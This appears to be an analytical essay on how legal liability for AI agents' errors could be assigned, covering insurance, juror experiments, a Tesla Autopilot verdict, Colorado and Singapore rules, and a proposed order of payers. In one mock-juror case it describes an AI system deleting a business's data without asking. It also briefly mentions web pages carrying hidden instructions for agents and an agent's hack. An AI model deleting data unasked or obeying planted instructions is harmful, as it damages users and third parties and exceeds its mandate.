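None of these models holds if the party that owes the money doesn't have it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone who can make an accident less likely by taking care, but who owns less than the accident would cost. A person with $30,000 who causes a loss of $100,000 can lose only $30,000, so they take care as if that were the whole loss. Under strict liability, people with less money take less care, and those with very little take none. People who can't pay for the full loss are also too willing to take up risky activities.

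Shavell finds that negligence works better in such cases, because a careful person owes nothing. The three-person deployer with $50,000 has no reason to add the confirmation step under strict liability, but under negligence it can spend $40,000 on the step, owe nothing and keep the other $10,000. Users then bear the remaining $60,000 of losses. Shavell assumes that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that when precautions cost money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence, although it does not in this example.

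Some AI companies already fit this description. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that many providers of AI legal services are young companies with limited funds, and that many also use their terms to limit what they owe.

Such a company has little reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites research on environmental damage which suggests that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

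Shavell shows that insurance can also make matters worse. If the insurer can't observe how much care a company takes, a fully insured company takes none, whereas an uninsured one still risks its own money. An insurer can easily check whether an agent has a confirmation step, but not how well the deployer tests each new version.

Compulsory insurance also works only if companies are willing to sell it. Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and other insurers have joined W. R. Berkley in filing to exclude AI risks, according to *Three Ceilings* (2026), and state regulators approved most of the filings. If the law required insurance that few firms sold, small deployers would have to close.

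The law could instead make a richer company pay whatever the deployer cannot. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) finds that making a platform pay is unnecessary if the firms that use it can pay for all the harm they cause. If they can't, making the platform pay the rest gives it a reason to audit them, block the harmful ones, and raise its prices.

The same argument applies to a developer that rents its model to deployers that have no money. But Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, warns that sharing liability with a platform can make sellers spend less on safety. Zennyo finds that shared liability has larger benefits when the platform screens out sellers that could not pay.

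### Too much caution

Liability can also make companies too careful, most likely when they pay for an agent's mistakes but get little of the benefit when it works well. In the million-task example, a payment firm that holds odd orders still spends 18 cents per order on reviews and the remaining refunds. If agent purchases bring in only 5 cents per order in extra fees, the firm does best to block the agent, even if each task is worth $1 to the user. A deployer could add the 18 cents to its price, but a bank can't easily charge its customers for each purchase by someone else's agent.

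Deployers have a similar reason to ask for too many confirmations. Suppose a second prompt would cost the deployer $2,000 a year and prevent another $10,000 of losses, but take users five seconds per order. If their time is worth $18 an hour, that comes to $25,000 over a million orders. The deployer gains $8,000 by adding the prompt, but the total cost rises by $17,000. Competition should limit this, because users will avoid an agent that keeps interrupting them. Competition works better here than for rare errors, since users notice prompts every day.

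Some useful agents may never reach the market. Tsoy finds that very strict safety standards could drive a model's developer out of business or lead deployers to stop using the model. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, making the developer liable can discourage people from using an AI system that would help them. For example, a doctor who isn't liable may expect that they won't bother to check the system's answers. If they also fear for their reputation, they may decide not to use it.

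Instead of withholding a risky system, a developer can release it in stages. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the law should set liability and the release schedule together for AI that attackers could misuse. A period of restricted access, which keeps attackers out while others prepare, can justify greater liability. If wide access is valuable enough, a shorter period and weaker liability may be better. These findings matter more for agents that can hack than for agents that buy spare parts.

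Small companies may leave the market even if they make few errors. Suppose insurers require an audit that costs $30,000 a year. The audit adds 3 cents per task for a deployer that handles a million tasks a year, but 60 cents for one that handles 50,000. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money can be even harsher. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. A rule that the owner must have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay $100,000 and would run the plant safely.

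Haykel discusses two ways to reduce these burdens. One gives companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits or disclose how their systems work. This would make their costs more predictable, but a company that had met the conditions would gain nothing by preventing further errors. The other is a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. If all 20 deployers paid equal amounts into such a fund, a deployer that added the confirmation step would prevent $140,000 of losses but reduce its own contribution by only $7,000. Because the step costs $40,000, contributions would have to depend on each deployer's own record of errors to give it a financial reason to add the step.

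## Fixing the payer in advance or judging fault case by case

A fixed rule names one party, such as the deployer, to pay for every agent error. Like a compensation fund, it settles claims quickly because nobody has to establish fault. But it sometimes charges a party that could not have prevented the error. If a seller lists a pack of ten parts as a single part and an agent orders it, even a careful deployer pays for the nine extra parts.

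A court that judged fault could make the seller pay instead, but it would need the agent's logs, an expert to explain them and a hearing.

### When an inquiry is worth its cost

After adding the confirmation step, the deployer in the million-task example still has 30 errors a year, each costing $2,000. Suppose a claim costs $50 to settle under a fixed rule and $1,500 if someone has to establish fault. Settling all 30 claims then costs $1,500 a year under the fixed rule and $45,000 if fault is judged case by case.

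If the inquiries show that users' careless instructions caused ten of the errors, $20,000 of losses moves from the deployer to those users, but the total loss stays the same. The inquiries are worth the extra $43,500 only if the prospect of them makes people careful enough to prevent that much loss, which is almost three-quarters of the $60,000 that remains. But a $500,000 inquiry adds only 5% to a $10 million loss.

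Fault is also hard to prove when an agent chooses its own steps. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine the human choices behind the agent, using its goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence. In the ten-parts purchase, a court could fault the deployer because nothing checked the order against the budget. This approach would give courts concrete evidence, but examining it would be expensive.

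### How mock jurors moved the blame

Judging fault case by case also depends on who judges. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans recruited online to divide fault for harm involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping call, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

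The data case involves an agent error. The owners of an electronics store and a neighbouring restaurant share a web server. The store owner manages it and has ignored two emails recommending free backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning his neighbour's files. The system finds that the server is full and deletes old order data without asking, which costs the store owner $100,000.

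The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

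In the first phase, 36% of participants put some of the fault on the AI system in at least one case. When they could no longer do so, they often moved that fault to the victim or the user. How often depends on the measure, as three participants' answers about the leaked manuscript show. In that case, an author lost a $100,000 book deal after an editor uploaded his novel to an AI system. All three had first put 10% of the fault on the author, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the editor and 15% on the AI system. Their second answers differed:

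| Participant | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | Deployer owes, if it pays only its own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

P167 gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer, much as the law holds an employer liable for a worker's fault. P099 raised everyone's share in proportion. P033 raised the author's and editor's shares much more than proportionally and lowered the deployer's.

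The broader measure counts any noticeable rise in the victim's or the user's share, so it includes both P099 and P033. By that measure, blame moved to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI system. The narrower measure counts only rises that are more than proportional, such as P033's, and gives 27%. The narrower figure is better evidence of bias, because American courts often increase shares proportionally when one of the parties at fault cannot pay.

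In an ordinary purchase, the victim and the user are the same person, so blame assigned to them in either role reduces what they can recover. California's AB 316 stops a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted on its own, but it cannot stop a juror from believing that and blaming the user.

Participants were better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault. They had also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Among parties they thought had caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% expected by chance. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares of fault were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% expected by chance.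 This fits Calabresi and Hirschoff's argument that courts find a ranking easier than a measurement. It also suggests that two juries could agree about who was most to blame and still award very different sums.

### Thresholds and joint liability

In some US states, a small change in the percentages of fault can greatly change how much someone pays or recovers. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Other states bar victims from recovering if they bear half the fault or more. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, even one who bears only 1% of the fault. Some states apply this rule only to defendants who bear at least 51%.

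Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people would adjust their findings to get around these thresholds. They taught some participants one of the four threshold rules and the others only rules that divide the loss in proportion to fault. Few answers crossed a threshold. Among participants who had learned a threshold rule, 10 of 258 answers did, compared with 3 of 131 among the rest. Nine of the ten changes helped the victim. Together, the threshold rules raised the share of answers on the victim's side by about 4 percentage points, but none of the four had a statistically significant effect alone.

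Participants who moved a fault percentage across a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51% and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the case. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation.

The paper proposes joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. Under this rule, on P033's figures, the author could collect $75,000 instead of $30,000 from the deployer if the editor had no money. The rule would not help when blame moves only to the victim, which happened in 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI system. It would also do little for the user with ten parts, since there is often no second defendant.

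Nguyen and colleagues argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a deployer pay. The experiment gives limited support for this, because participants were not told whether anyone was rich or poor. A juror who can see that the defendants are a large AI company and a restaurant owner has more reason to adjust the figures. The estimates for each rule are also imprecise. For the 51% rule, the estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a shift of about 15 points.

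The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and worked alone from one-paragraph summaries. They heard no witnesses or lawyers and did not deliberate, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion would correct these shifts in blame or make them larger. No comparison group answered twice without learning anything new, so some people may have changed their answers just because they were asked again. Most disputes over an $1,800 purchase would also be decided by a small-claims judge or an arbitrator, not a jury.

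### A jury divides fault between a driver and Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a person and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

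In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

The jury could consider both the design of the car and the fact that McGee, the driver, took his eyes off the road. A rule that always made the maker pay would have ignored McGee's inattention, and Tesla would have had no reason to improve Autopilot if drivers always paid.

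But the verdict is not final. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. That July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows the appeal as pending and lists a brief by business groups supporting Tesla.

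More than seven years after the crash, the victims still do not know how much they will receive from the verdict. The result was also hard to predict. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. A long and expensive trial is justified when someone has died, but not when an AI agent has made a bad purchase.

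### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Legislators can make fault easier to judge by deciding beforehand how to divide it and which records companies must keep. Colorado did some of this in May 2026 with a law that covers automated decisions made from January 1, 2027 about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), courts in discrimination cases must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

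The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. A large developer therefore can't use its standard terms to pass its share of that liability to a small deployer, though it often can with other losses. Both companies may still buy insurance.

The law also lets a court assign part of the liability to the claimant only if existing law already allows it, which limits the shift of blame that Nguyen and colleagues found. But it creates no new joint and several liability, so if a bankrupt deployer bears 70% of the fault and the developer bears 30%, the claimant may recover only 30% of the damages.

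Developers and deployers must keep records, such as version numbers and lists of changes, for at least three years. These would help a court establish which system made a decision, but not necessarily why. The law wouldn't cover the ten-parts purchase, because it deals with decisions about people's access to important services and opportunities. Its ban on shifting liability by contract would still be worth copying for purchases, because developers and deployers have a reason to prevent losses if each must bear its share.

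### Singapore's order of payers

Singapore chose a middle course for *phishing*, in which scammers use fake messages or websites to steal someone's login. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). The framework lists the duties of banks and phone companies and puts the possible payers in a fixed order, which regulators call a "waterfall":

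1. If the bank failed any of its duties, it pays the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed one, the phone company pays the whole loss.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework* explains that phone companies must filter out text messages with malicious links and block messages that use an organization's name but come from unauthorized senders. Banks must block or hold transfers for at least 24 hours when someone is rapidly draining a large balance. An investigator checks whether the bank held the transfer or the phone company ran the filter, rather than dividing fault into percentages.

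Customers file their claim with the bank, which checks its own compliance first and brings in the phone company if the scam came by text message. This is convenient, but it lets the bank judge itself. Customers who disagree can go to an independent disputes centre, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2023) describes.

The framework has not ended disputes. *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S'pore on the rise* (Chor, 2025) reports that the centre received 94 scam and fraud claims against digital banks in the first eight months of 2025, up from 42 in all of 2024. Many of these may concern scams that the framework doesn't cover. According to Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud* (2024), it excludes malware scams and payments the customer meant to make. The second exclusion would probably also rule out most purchases made by agents.

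Fixed duties also affect people with no claim. The official *Written Reply to Singapore Parliamentary Questions*, published by Mondo Visione, acknowledges that many of the payments banks flag are legitimate and that the 24-hour hold has inconvenienced some customers.

### The same order for an agent error

A similar order for agent errors could start with the deployer, which can probably prevent most of them at the lowest cost:

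| Order | Party | Duty fixed in advance | Records needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deployer | Compare each order with the user's stated limits, and ask before exceeding one | The instruction, the order, and any prompt and reply | Deployer; the merchant also has the order |
| 2 | Model developer | Tell deployers about known faults and changes to the model | Test results, version history and notices | Developer; deployers also have the notices |
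| 3 | Payment firm | Enforce the card's spending limit, and block the agent when the user asks | Limit settings, payment requests and the time of the user's report | Payment firm |
| 4 | Platform | Remove pages that it knows contain hidden instructions for agents | The page as the agent saw it, and earlier complaints | Platform |
| 5 | User | Bears the loss if everyone else met their duties | The confirmation email and any report of the error | User |

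In the ten-parts purchase, the deployer's records would show that the user asked for one part under $200 and that the agent ordered ten without checking first, so the deployer would pay the $1,800. If the deployer had checked and the user had approved the $2,000 total, the deployer would have met its duty. The claim would then pass down the list, and the payment firm would pay if it had failed to enforce a $200 limit on the card.

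A party that could not produce a required record would count as having failed its duty, because otherwise a deployer could escape liability by deleting its logs. Signed authorizations and the merchant's copy of the order would make altered logs easier to detect. Ordinary software should record each step, because an agent's own account may be wrong. These records would contain private details, so companies should delete them once the deadline for claims has passed.

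This design has a weakness when two parties fail at once. If deployers failed their duty in nine out of ten cases, a developer that hid a known fault would pay in at most one case in ten. The law could let the deployer recover part of the loss from a developer that had also failed. The companies could then settle many claims together by investigating a sample. If there were 1,000 claims of $2,000 and each investigation cost $1,500, investigating them all would cost $1.5 million, while investigating 50 chosen at random would cost $75,000. If the developer had contributed to 40% of the sampled losses, it could pay an agreed share of the loss in 40% of all the claims. The true percentage might differ by more than ten points, but that matters less between two companies than to a user waiting for a refund.

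A fixed order of payers also works only if those payers have money. Singapore's banks and phone companies can usually pay, unlike a three-person deployer with no insurance or backing from a store. Someone who runs free agent software on their own computer is their own deployer, so they would hold the main records and usually bear the loss themselves.

Yes-or-no duties also suit some precautions better than others. An investigator can easily check whether a deployer asked for confirmation, but how well a model resists hidden instructions is a matter of degree. A required test score would turn it into a yes-or-no question, though developers might then train for the test. Unusual errors are harder still, because there may be no duty that covers them. The hack by Alice's agent is probably one of these, and if the cloud company lost millions, a full inquiry into fault would be worth the expense.
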